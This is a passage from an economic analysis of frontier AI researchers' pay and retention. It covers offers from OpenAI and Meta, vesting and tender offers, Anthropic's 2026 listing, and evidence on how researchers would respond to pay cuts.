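The best-known recruits cost OpenAI much more. Its tax filing for 2016 lists more than $1.9 million for Sutskever and more than $800,000 for Ian Goodfellow, who joined only in March. Both figures include signing bonuses. Goodfellow had been earning about $765,000 a year at Google, mostly in stock, so he probably took little or no pay cut. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that money was not Goodfellow's main concern, but that Goodfellow wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman asked Musk how far to raise such offers, and Musk told him to go higher. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months.

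Sutskever probably gave up more. If he accepted $1.9 million and refused "multiple times" that amount, he turned down at least $3.8 million. But he could afford to pass up the extra money because he had shared in the sale of Geoffrey Hinton's company to Google.

At least one researcher hesitated over OpenAI's pay and did not join. Andrew Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook in early 2016, when OpenAI was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was close to saying yes but worried about the pay cut (Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*). Tulloch joined seven years later, when ChatGPT was famous and the company's valuation had soared. Accounts of OpenAI's early days are mostly about the people who joined and rarely mention those who stayed away because of the pay, which makes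 early AI researchers look less interested in money than they were.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In mid-2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to catch up in AI by hiring his rivals' researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that the largest packages were worth $300 million over four years. Recruits could turn much of this pay into cash quickly, and Meta also compensated them for stock they forfeited by leaving their old employers.

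The best-known figure, $100 million, is in dispute. Altman said publicly that Meta was making offers of that size to his staff. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined several kinds of pay. *AI 人才的天价年薪* (宁明亮, 2026) reports all three accounts. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that the $100 million was total pay for the first year of larger, multi-year deals.

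Altman had reason to overstate the figure, because a high one made the staff who refused look principled, and Gizmodo reports that he called Meta's approach mercenary. Meta had reason to understate it, because its existing engineers might have resented what newcomers were getting.

Competition can explain why much of this pay may be economic rent. 宁明亮 argues that companies base their bids on what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, and one researcher who improves the training method may save tens of millions in computing. Suppose a researcher is worth $60 million to one company and $40 million to another, and would do the work for $1 million. The first company has to bid slightly more than $40 million to win, so about $39 million of the pay is economic rent. A star can also be worth more than their own work because other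 researchers follow them. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz in 2018 that hiring a star also meant hiring "everyone they attract".

Most people whom Meta approached did not move. By the start of August 2025 it had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10, Jin and Hagey report. It had also hired at least two people from Anthropic, both of whom had previously worked at Meta for years. The share of firm offers accepted was probably higher than one in ten, since some of those contacted may never have received one. By the autumn Meta had hired more than 50 specialists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple, Anthropic and xAI, according to The American Bazaar.

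People who knew about their decisions said the OpenAI researchers who refused did so because they thought OpenAI was closest to building general AI, wanted to work at a smaller company, and did not want their work to end up in a product that depended on advertising. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei declined to match Meta's offers because he thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached.

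Stories about recruits leaving Meta appeared within weeks, but some of the people in them were long-serving staff. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025) reported that, as of 29 August, only one member of TBD Lab, the small team at the centre of the campaign, had left, and two other recruits had never started. A year later, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that several prized recruits had left, some for OpenAI, but did not say how many.

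### Andrew Tulloch and Thinking Machines

Tulloch had by then left OpenAI and helped to found Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Zuckerberg offered to buy the company. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. Jin and Hagey report that he offered Tulloch a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. That total depended on top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned down the offer, and none of his colleagues left either.

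Jacobs wrote in *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* that money alone could not win over a growing number of these people. Two months later Tulloch joined Meta. A Thinking Machines spokesperson said he had left "for personal reasons", according to Reuters. Nobody has disclosed what Meta finally paid him.

Some of his colleagues also left. In January 2026 three members of the founding team went back to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). Kahn and Goldman reported the view that the departures were about money more than anything else, since bigger rivals offered faster vesting and were closer to a stock market listing. Money cannot explain every case. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, said the role was damaging her health, and then went to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. Five founding members moved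 to Meta in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*.

By September 2026, two of the three who had returned to OpenAI had left again, one for Google and the other for Meta (杨, 2026, *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*). Tulloch left Meta that month, after less than a year. He had waited until the company launched its AI assistant, Muse, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic. No outlet has reported his reasons, and his career could support either side of the dispute. He turned down OpenAI when it paid less than Facebook, turned down Meta when it reportedly offered a fortune, then joined Meta and left again.

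Part of the mistake in 2025 was to treat one refusal as final. Suppose a researcher gets an attractive offer every month and has a 95% chance of refusing each one. The chance that they refuse all twelve in a year is only 54%. A company could therefore lose almost half of its researchers in a year and still truthfully say that they had refused nearly every offer.

### What a refusal reveals

The formula for reservation pay gives a way to test the inference that someone who refuses $100 million cannot care much about money. With the rival's offer as *O* and the present job's non-pay advantages as *A*, a person who stays at current pay *W* shows that

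*A* ≥ *O* − *W*

If a researcher refuses $100 million and would receive $2 million by staying, they value the present job's other advantages at $98 million or more, which would be remarkable. If they would receive $90 million by staying, the refusal shows only that they value those advantages at $10 million or more. Newspapers report the offer but almost never know what the researcher would receive by staying.

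For staff at a fast-growing private company, *W* depends mainly on what they expect their stock to be worth. For example, a researcher with $25 million of unvested stock who thinks it has a 40% chance of rising tenfold, and will otherwise keep its value, would expect it to be worth $115 million on average. If she did not mind the risk, she could refuse a rival's offer of $100 million in total to give up the stock, even if she cared only about money. Meta did compensate recruits for forfeited stock, but a payment at the current value would not have covered the growth she expected.

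Such expectations would have been right at Anthropic. The stock that Amodei received in June 2025 had risen about fifteenfold by the listing in November 2026. A colleague with $7 million of unvested stock on the same terms who turned down $100 million from Meta that summer would have done better by staying, before tax and ignoring any change in Meta's share price. Employees who stayed at OpenAI could sell sooner. In October 2025 more than 600 of them sold about $6.6 billion of stock, roughly $11 million each on average, and 75 sold the maximum of $30 million, according to 宁明亮.

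The reasons people gave for refusing may also have been partly financial. Someone who thinks OpenAI is closest to building general AI has both a scientific and a financial reason to stay, because the winner's shares should be worth the most. Tulloch owned part of Thinking Machines, though the size of his stake is not public. The company was valued at $12 billion, and by January 2026 it was in talks at about $50 billion. A founder with 3% would have held $360 million on paper at the lower valuation and $1.5 billion at the higher one, as much as Meta's reported maximum.

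People who refuse offers may also be rich already. Tulloch had spent 11 years at Facebook and reached one of its highest technical ranks. An extra $100 million would change life much less for someone with $50 million than for someone with student debt, so a rich person's refusal is poor evidence of how new graduates would respond.

Still, some refusals suggest that things other than pay mattered. Meta's offers included money that recruits could have soon, while stock in a private company might have become worthless. A cautious person who cared only about pay would often have taken the safer money. The staff who turned it down must have been unusually confident in their employer, unusually willing to take risks, or attached to the work and the people. More than 20 OpenAI colleagues followed Murati to Thinking Machines when it had no product, which is hard to explain without some loyalty to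 her. But they also stood to gain from joining early if the company became very valuable.

### Who leaves and who stays

Individual stories can mislead because journalists pick the dramatic ones. Company-wide figures come from three private firms that compile them from public profiles, and each has a commercial interest in the subject. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, uses its data to help the companies it invests in hire people. Zeki Data and People in AI compile data on technical staff, and interest in the competition for staff helps advertise their work.

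The widely quoted retention rates come from SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), and Fortune (2025) gives them for four companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies and counted how many people each company hired for every one who left. The table gives Zeki's figures for 2025, except for DeepMind.

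| | Two-year retention (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in mid-2026, down from 12 in 2023 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 |

Anthropic's ratio of 22 looks like extraordinary loyalty, but much of it comes from growth. If a company loses a share *q* of its staff in a year and grows by a share *g*, then

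hires per leaver = (*g* + *q*) / *q* = 1 + *g*/*q*

The number of people a company hires for each leaver depends on its growth as well as its ability to keep staff. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year, one that doubles in size will hire 11 people for each leaver, while one that grows by 10% will hire two. Zeki says that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If 2025 was a typical year, the same arithmetic implies that Anthropic lost about 7% of these staff and OpenAI about 21%. OpenAI's loss rate would then be three times Anthropic's, which is a large gap but smaller than the fourfold difference in hires per leaver.

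SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic was the smaller company and was hiring quickly, so the ratios would have favored it even if engineers liked all three employers equally.

None of this evidence distinguishes loyalty to Anthropic's mission from the appeal of its stock, which rose steeply over the same period. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reports that Anthropic pays more than any other AI company. According to Axios, Amodei has worried that new staff are coming for the money.

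According to less favourable figures that circulated in 2026, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 in the year to August. 宁明亮 attributes these figures to People in AI, which also estimated that Meta lost about 19% of its research scientists in the year, the highest rate among four frontier AI companies. He warns that the data come from LinkedIn profiles and keyword searches, so they can indicate a direction but are not a full count. If eight people were wrongly counted as leavers, Meta would have had a net gain of one instead of a net loss of seven.

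The other firms' figures instead show Meta gaining more people than it lost. SignalFire counted two engineers joining Meta for each one who left in the year to August 2025, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), and Zeki counted three. These figures could all be correct, because they cover different jobs and different months. Meta's ratio could plausibly have worsened in late 2025 and 2026, and some of those who left may have been laid off.

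A total of 785 leavers at a rate of 19% implies a pool of more than 4,000 research scientists, about 80 times the number of specialists Meta recruited in the summer of 2025. Most people in that pool had never received one of Zuckerberg's huge offers, so the 19% rate is not evidence that such offers failed to keep people. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) left Meta's AI division out of its analysis of frontier AI companies because LinkedIn does not list the division separately from the rest of Meta.

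### What an acceptance reveals

Accepted offers are better evidence that pay matters, especially when the researcher seems to give something up. Researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in mid-2025 were joining a company that was behind its rivals and whose latest model had had a lukewarm reception. But Meta also offered plenty of computing power and more senior roles. Shengjia Zhao, one of the OpenAI recruits, became head of its new superintelligence team. So even these moves do not isolate the effect of pay.

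These offers also show only where people choose to do AI research. Suppose two companies employ 500 researchers each, and one raises pay by 50% and draws 200 people from the other. Its workforce has grown by 40%, so the labour supply elasticity it faces is 0.8. But the field still has 1,000 researchers, so its overall response to the raise is zero.

Many AI researchers who change jobs go on building frontier AI for a direct rival. Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least three in five joined a rival. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, went from a start-up to Google in a deal worth more than $2 billion and then left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

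The departures from DeepMind also show how hard it is to attribute a researcher's move to money. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and the attraction of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. They also described low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. In 2025 DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing, with a six-month embargo on some papers, and organised more of its work around Google's Gemini models. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Of the 29 people credited on the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 have left. In the year to July 2026 DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel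 Prize for that work, went to Anthropic, two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

Pay may be less decisive for top researchers because several companies now offer them similarly high amounts. If every company offers a researcher $20 million a year, even one who cares mainly about money has to choose by something else, such as computing power, colleagues or the freedom to pick projects. The researcher would then seem indifferent to money, but might have refused any company that offered $2 million.

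The bidding does bring some new people into the field. Anthropic recruits heavily from Google and Meta but also from the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, and more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Pay is more likely to have decided whether recruits from other industries work on AI at all than whether a researcher who has already moved between OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic does.

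## How unvested stock holds people, and what they do once rich

Researchers who leave an AI company lose any stock that has not vested, whether they go to a rival or resign on principle. If the share price has risen sharply since the grant, the loss can be many times a year's salary, so people who would rather leave may stay to keep the stock. Researchers who have already sold millions of dollars' worth could afford to stop working, so whether they continue is evidence of how much money motivates them.

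### What quitting costs

Suppose a company gives a new researcher 48,000 shares at $100 each, a grant worth $4.8 million. A quarter of the shares vest after 12 months, and then 1,000 vest each month for three years. The share price triples to $300 within her first four months and stays there.

| When she quits | Stock she keeps | Stock she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | Nothing | $14.4 million |
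| Month 12, just after the first shares vest | $3.6 million | $10.8 million |
| Month 36 | $10.8 million | $3.6 million |

She would lose these amounts by retiring or joining a university. Moving to a similar company would cost less, because the new employer would give her stock too. After the first year, the cost of moving is

*C* = *n*(*s* − *o*)

where *n* is the number of months left on her grant, *s* is the value of the stock that vests each month, and *o* is the monthly value of the stock in the new job. If a rival offers the same $4.8 million over four years that she started with, *o* is $100,000, while *s* has risen to $300,000. Moving just after month 12 then costs her $7.2 million, and moving after month 36 costs $2.4 million.

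A rival company that badly wanted a researcher could pay for the stock she forfeited, as Meta did for its recruits in 2025, so she would lose no money by moving. A university or charity could not afford to do that. Unvested stock therefore makes it much more expensive to leave the field than to change employers, and a researcher who leaves the field because she has come to think the work is wrong loses all of it.

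Unvested stock does less to keep people when the share price falls. If the shares in the example dropped to $33, staying would earn her $33,000 a month in stock and moving would earn her $100,000. Dunford, Oler and Boudreau (2008), in *Underwater stock options drive top executives turnover*, studied executives at listed American firms between 1996 and 2006 and found that they were more likely to leave voluntarily the further the share price fell below the exercise price of their options.

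The options of Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, show how large the effect can be when the share price rises. Financial Express reports that his unvested options were worth about $134 million at the end of 2025, when the share price was $17.66. About 290,000 options vested each month he stayed, for a gain at that price of about $4.8 million after the exercise price, nearly seven times his annual salary. At the listing price of $83, each month's options were worth about $24 million. Anthropic gave him no new stock in 2025, so the increase came entirely from the share price.

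### When firms let options vest early

Comparing firms with long and short vesting periods is a poor way to tell whether vesting keeps people, because firms may choose longer periods when rivals are trying to hire their staff. Several older studies found no link between unvested stock and departures.

Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) got around this problem in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* by using a change in American accounting rules. The new rule, adopted in December 2004, made firms count the cost of stock options in their accounts, including options already granted but not yet vested. Firms could avoid the charge on these existing options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did. Their chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner on average, so a chief executive who left could keep about $800,000 more than before, roughly a year's worth of stock pay.

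The deadline for vesting options early depended on when a firm's financial year ended. Firms whose year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, and the others had until 2006. Firms had chosen their year-ends long before the rule existed, so the timing was close to random. Departures rose first at the firms that acted in 2005 and a year later at those that acted in 2006. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of options that vested early raised the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily from 5% to 21.2%. For top executives more broadly, the departure rate rose from 8.8% to 21.3%.

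Among firms that let options vest early, those that lost executives then raised the pay of the executives who stayed by 11% on average and paid new chief executives 32% more, compared with those that lost nobody. Unvested options had apparently kept some executives in their jobs for less than they could earn elsewhere.

In an earlier draft, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015) point out that the estimate applies to firms whose decision depended on the deadline, and those firms may not be typical. They also mention Angela Ahrendts, the head of the fashion house Burberry, whose unvested stock delayed her departure but did not prevent it. She announced in 2013 that she was leaving for Apple, then stayed for almost another year, until £8 million of her stock had vested.

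### Delay or loyalty

Ordinary employees seem to behave much as Ahrendts did. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied turnover at firms that gave options to large parts of their workforce. Turnover was about 2 percentage points a year lower for three years after a large grant. Typical turnover is 20% and about half of staff receive the options, so option holders were roughly a fifth less likely to leave. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to reverse 87% of the reduction.

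At a firm with 1,000 staff and 20% annual turnover, such a grant would mean 20 fewer departures in each of the three years, or 60 in all. About 52 extra people would then leave in the fourth year. Over four years, 792 people would leave instead of 800.

Turnover fell only when the stock market had done well since the grant, which supports the idea that the options caused the drop. If the grants had simply coincided with a happier workforce, the market should have mattered less.

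Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used individual employee records to compare when people quit with when their options vested. The rate of quitting rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after vesting. They estimated that options delayed departures by three to five months. The effect was larger when the options were worth more, and it did not appear among people who left involuntarily.

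A delay of a few months is short, but it was measured at ordinary companies, and some AI stock has risen far more than theirs. According to a New York Times analysis in Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, an employee who received options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would on average hold about $66 million of stock once it all vests. Companies can also make new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so that employees always have unvested stock to lose by leaving. Unvested stock should therefore hold people more strongly at frontier AI companies, though no study has measured its effect there.

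Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports that Andrew Benson of Hill, a marketplace for private shares, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that its staff knew how much leaving would cost them. His explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's guess about why they stay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

OpenAI dropped its six-month wait, which makes a job there less risky for a recruit who might be unhappy or get dismissed, but only slightly weakens the incentive to stay for the rest of the grant. In the worked example, a researcher with no waiting period who left at month 5 would keep 5,000 shares, worth $1.5 million, and still lose $12.9 million.

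Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first vesting date, Axios' *Scoop* reported. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic has not disclosed how much stock he gave up. If his grant vested over four years, with an eighth vesting at month six, staying until then would have gained him only that eighth.

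His case shows that unvested stock does not hold everyone, and it makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic. But it is weak evidence about how much money matters to him. He still holds stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he was not risking everything and still gains if the industry prospers. He also joined Anthropic only months before its listing, so his grant had little time to grow, and someone who joined in 2024 would have had far more to lose.

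Other researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked at their companies for years, so their stock had presumably vested, according to Axios. Vesting may have delayed their resignations, or people may need years inside a company to become alarmed. Anyone who privately decided to leave and then waited for a vesting date would look like any other departing employee.

Anthropic could test this with its own records. It has hired more than 4,000 people since the end of 2024 and knows when each of them reaches the six-month mark. If few people quit in months four and five and many quit in month seven, the wait has been keeping some of them from leaving.

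### Selling stock before a listing

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic became rich well before either company listed. OpenAI has held at least eight share sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). Most of that came from the $6.6 billion tender offer of October 2025, in which about 75 people each sold the maximum of $30 million.

Someone who paid a third of $30 million in tax and invested the rest at a 4% return would have $800,000 a year for life without working. If only money kept these people at OpenAI, many of them would probably have left. There are no published figures on how many did.

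The companies seem to expect tender offers to help keep people. Javier Avalos, who runs the data company Caplight, said employees who have been fully vested for some time press a company to let them sell shares. Staff may owe tax on stock they cannot yet sell. Someone who can sell some stock each year has less reason to leave in frustration.

Anthropic employees could sell shares in early 2026, when the company was valued at $350 billion. Investors had lined up as much as $6 billion, but employees sold less than that because many preferred to keep their shares, according to SightsIn Plus. Anthropic's valuation had more than quadrupled by November, so those who kept their shares gained from waiting. They probably didn't need the cash urgently, though they may also have been holding out for a higher price.

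### The Anthropic listing

Many more people became rich on paper when Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Hill estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the staff, held stock worth more than $1 million, and about 2,800 held more than $10 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Hill probably counted unvested stock, since Sacra estimated that only 2,800 people had at least $1 million vested. If both estimates are right, at least 2,300 employees would fall below $1 million in stock by leaving now.

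Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the sales allowed on the first day and after the annual results, most staff must sell through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must then wait at least 60 days before selling. The founders must wait longer, until about May 2027 to sell up to 29% of their holdings and until November 2027 at the latest to sell the rest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

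Anthropic's lock-up, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell, covers former employees as well as current ones, so people who quit keep their vested shares. The lock-up delays their cash, but only unvested stock gives them a financial reason to stay.

On the day of the listing, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would now leave. After two weeks of trading, it is too early to tell. Departure figures for 2027 will be more informative, particularly if they separate people who stop work or join a charity from those who take another job in AI.

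Published retention rates do not help much either. SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic held its first buyback in May 2025, so the figure mostly measures how many people stayed before the company gave them a chance to sell their stock and become rich.

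Under the two-year service rule that The Decoder reported for that buyback, someone who had joined 25 months earlier could sell stock, but someone who had joined 23 months earlier could not. Comparing how many of each group left over the next year could in principle isolate the effect of cash. But Anthropic had only about 300 employees in late 2023, so too few had joined close to the cut-off for the comparison to be precise.

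### Rich researchers who are still working

Several well-known researchers have kept working despite having more money than they could need. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI after a deal with Google worth more than $2 billion. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) lists him with John Jumper, Lilian Weng and others who changed companies and kept building AI. This sample is biased, because researchers who retire young rarely make the news.

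Some of Anthropic's early employees are rich and worried about AI, but still work there. According to Weinberg, some signed a petition in July 2026 asking the American government to lead an effort to pace the development of AI. One of them, Nicholas Joseph, who was responsible for training Anthropic's model, warned in the petition that a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities might be dangerous for society. These employees would keep their vested stock if they resigned, so fear of losing it cannot explain why they stay. They may have large unvested grants, or they may think they can do more good inside the company.

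Anthropic's managers treat the wealth as a possible threat to its mission. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate said on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would be unhappy. The question may deter some people who only want money, but it is now public and some candidates pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching, so a good answer is weak evidence that a candidate cares about more than money.

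### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give 80% of their stock to charity. Those shares are worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. The pledge is unusually large, but each founder would still keep about $4 billion, so it is little help in judging whether they would do the work for an ordinary salary.

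The founders cannot yet sell most of their shares, so nobody can judge whether they will keep the promise. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

People who plan to give their money away may want the company to grow as much as people who plan to keep it. A founder who cares about malaria, for example, can pay for twice as many treatments if the share price doubles. Anthropic strengthens this incentive by matching employees' gifts of stock. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one. An early employee who gives away $10 million of stock therefore directs $40 million to charity.

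People can give away stock and still keep control. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power" (quoted in Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust elects most of the directors, though the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees also get extra votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge. Some of these people may care more about influencing how AI develops than about wealth, and the pledge is consistent with that.

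### What lottery winners do

Lotteries give a cleaner test of how wealth affects people's willingness to work, because winners are chosen by chance. Researchers who become rich in a tender offer are unusual in other ways, such as being talented or loving their jobs, and those qualities are hard to separate from the effect of the money. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, compared Swedish lottery players who won different amounts. Winners earned modestly less from work. The drop was immediate and lasting, and was similar across age, education and sex.

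They estimated that each extra dollar of wealth reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for a 20-year-old and by 4 cents for a 60-year-old. A straight line between the two gives about 14 cents at age 30, so a 30-year-old who wins $1 million would earn about $140,000 less over a lifetime, or about $4,000 a year over a 35-year career. Most people who win that much therefore keep working.

At the same rate, a $30 million windfall would reduce lifetime earnings by $4.2 million. That is more than most people earn in their lives, so an ordinary winner would probably stop working. For a researcher paid $2 million a year, it is about two years' pay. High earners who keep working after a huge windfall may therefore be responding to wealth much as everyone else does.

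This calculation extrapolates far beyond the Swedish results, because the prizes were much smaller than $30 million. An early draft, *The Effect of Wealth on Household Labor Supply* (2013), found no sign that larger prizes had a disproportionate effect, but that holds only for the prize sizes in the data. Lottery winners also have the same wage as before, while a researcher who sells stock may still be earning millions a year, which is a further reason to stay.

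### Why people keep working when they are rich

One version of the claim that researchers work for money is that they want enough to live well and would stop once they had it. Rich researchers who keep working are good evidence against this version. Economists often assume that doubling a person's wealth always adds about the same amount of satisfaction. If so, another $1 million after tax adds about 50 times as much satisfaction for a new graduate with $100,000 as for a colleague with $20 million. If both do the same job with the same dedication, something other than money must be motivating the rich one, unless their next stock grant is enormous.

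Rao's options were gaining $24 million a month at the listing price, which would tempt even someone who was already rich. So a researcher's decision to stay while holding a large unvested grant is weaker evidence against the claim that money drives career choices than a decision to stay after everything has vested.

People may also want wealth for reasons that have no natural stopping point. Some compare themselves with their colleagues, and a person with $30 million may feel poor beside someone with $300 million. Those who fear a permanent underclass may think no amount is enough to protect their children.

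Money could also have brought people into the field without being what keeps them there. Someone who joined for the stock in 2023 may by now have close friends at work, a reputation to protect and a sincere belief in the company's mission, and would still have all three after selling $30 million of stock. Lower pay might have kept that person out at the start, even though cutting it later would not make them leave.

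## How many would leave if pay fell, and which ones?

If pay fell, the number of researchers who would leave or never join would depend mainly on how far their pay exceeds the lowest they would accept, and on whether one company or all of them cut pay. Nobody has tried such a cut on frontier AI researchers, so the evidence comes from other scientists, engineers and a few hiring experiments.

### Three researchers and a pay cut

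Imagine three researchers, Carl, Dina and Ewa, who each earn $1.5 million a year at a frontier AI company and could earn $400,000 outside the field. Carl would enjoy both jobs equally. Dina values the computers and colleagues that come with frontier work at an extra $250,000 a year. Ewa thinks the work may do great harm, and would want $300,000 a year more to do it than to do another job. Their reservation pay is therefore $400,000 for Carl, $150,000 for Dina and $700,000 for Ewa. The table shows what they would do if every frontier AI company cut pay.

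| New pay | Carl | Dina | Ewa |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 (a 50% cut) | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| $600,000 (a 60% cut) | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| $300,000 (an 80% cut) | Leaves | Stays | Leaves |

All three would stay if their pay were halved, because $3.25 million of the $4.5 million they earn between them is economic rent, meaning pay beyond what it takes to keep them. Only the person with a moral objection would leave after a 60% cut, and only the enthusiast would stay after an 80% cut.

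Suppose one company cuts pay by 20% while its rivals still pay $1.5 million. Dina can find the same computing power at a rival, and Ewa would feel no worse there than she does now. All three would gain $300,000 a year by moving, so the company could lose all of them, even though nobody would leave if every company cut pay by 50%. No company has much reason to cut pay alone, even if its managers know that most of the pay is rent.

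### From three people to thousands

In a real workforce, the labour supply elasticity at any level of pay depends on how many people are close to leaving at that level. For Carl, Dina and Ewa, it is zero until pay falls to $700,000, because none of them would leave before then.

Economists often simplify by assuming that the elasticity, *ε*, is the same at every level of pay. If pay then falls from *W*₀ to *W*₁,

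share who stay = (*W*₁ / *W*₀)^*ε*

With an elasticity of 0.2, halving pay keeps 0.5^0.2, or about 87% of people, and loses 13%.

| Elasticity | Leave if pay halves | Leave if pay falls by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 80% |
| 2.0 | 75% | 96% |

The formula is least reliable for large cuts, because departures would probably bunch together as pay approached what people could earn elsewhere. An elasticity measured among people paid close to that level can be very misleading for people who earn several times what they could elsewhere.

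### Engineers and computer scientists

Studies of scientists and engineers give very different answers, partly because they cover different lengths of time. Training takes years, so the number of qualified people can hardly change at first. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that American government spending on research significantly raised scientists' wages, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often do defence work. Most research spending goes on salaries, and he describes the supply of research workers as "quite inelastic", so much of the extra money went to higher pay. He concluded that the usual estimates of the spending's effectiveness may be 30% to 50% too high. By the same reasoning, a general pay cut would at first lower researchers' incomes without causing many to leave.

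Over a longer period, students can choose a different career. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that American students' decisions to study engineering were very sensitive to career prospects. In the early 2000s, oil prices rose just as a generation of petroleum engineers was retiring, and starting salaries jumped. The number of petroleum engineering graduates from American universities quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*.

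The estimate closest to AI comes from the internet boom. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) built a model in which students choose a degree and graduates then decide each year whether to move into or out of computing. Switching occupations is harder at some ages than at others. They adjusted the model to match American pay, employment and degrees in 1994 and 2004, then simulated a permanent 1% rise in computer scientists' pay. In the long run, the number of Americans in computing jobs rose by about 5.4%, and enrolment in computer science by about 11.6%. Students responded almost at once, but after one year employment had risen by much less than 5.4%.

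An elasticity of 5.4 would mean that halving pay at frontier AI companies left only about 2% of researchers in their jobs, which is hard to believe. During the internet boom, computer scientists earned roughly the same as other technical workers, so many people were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of job and a small raise could draw them into computing. Computer scientists' relative pay rose by only 3.2% between 1994 and 2004, yet employment in computing grew by 41%. Few frontier AI researchers can be that close to indifference, because another field would pay them a fraction as much.

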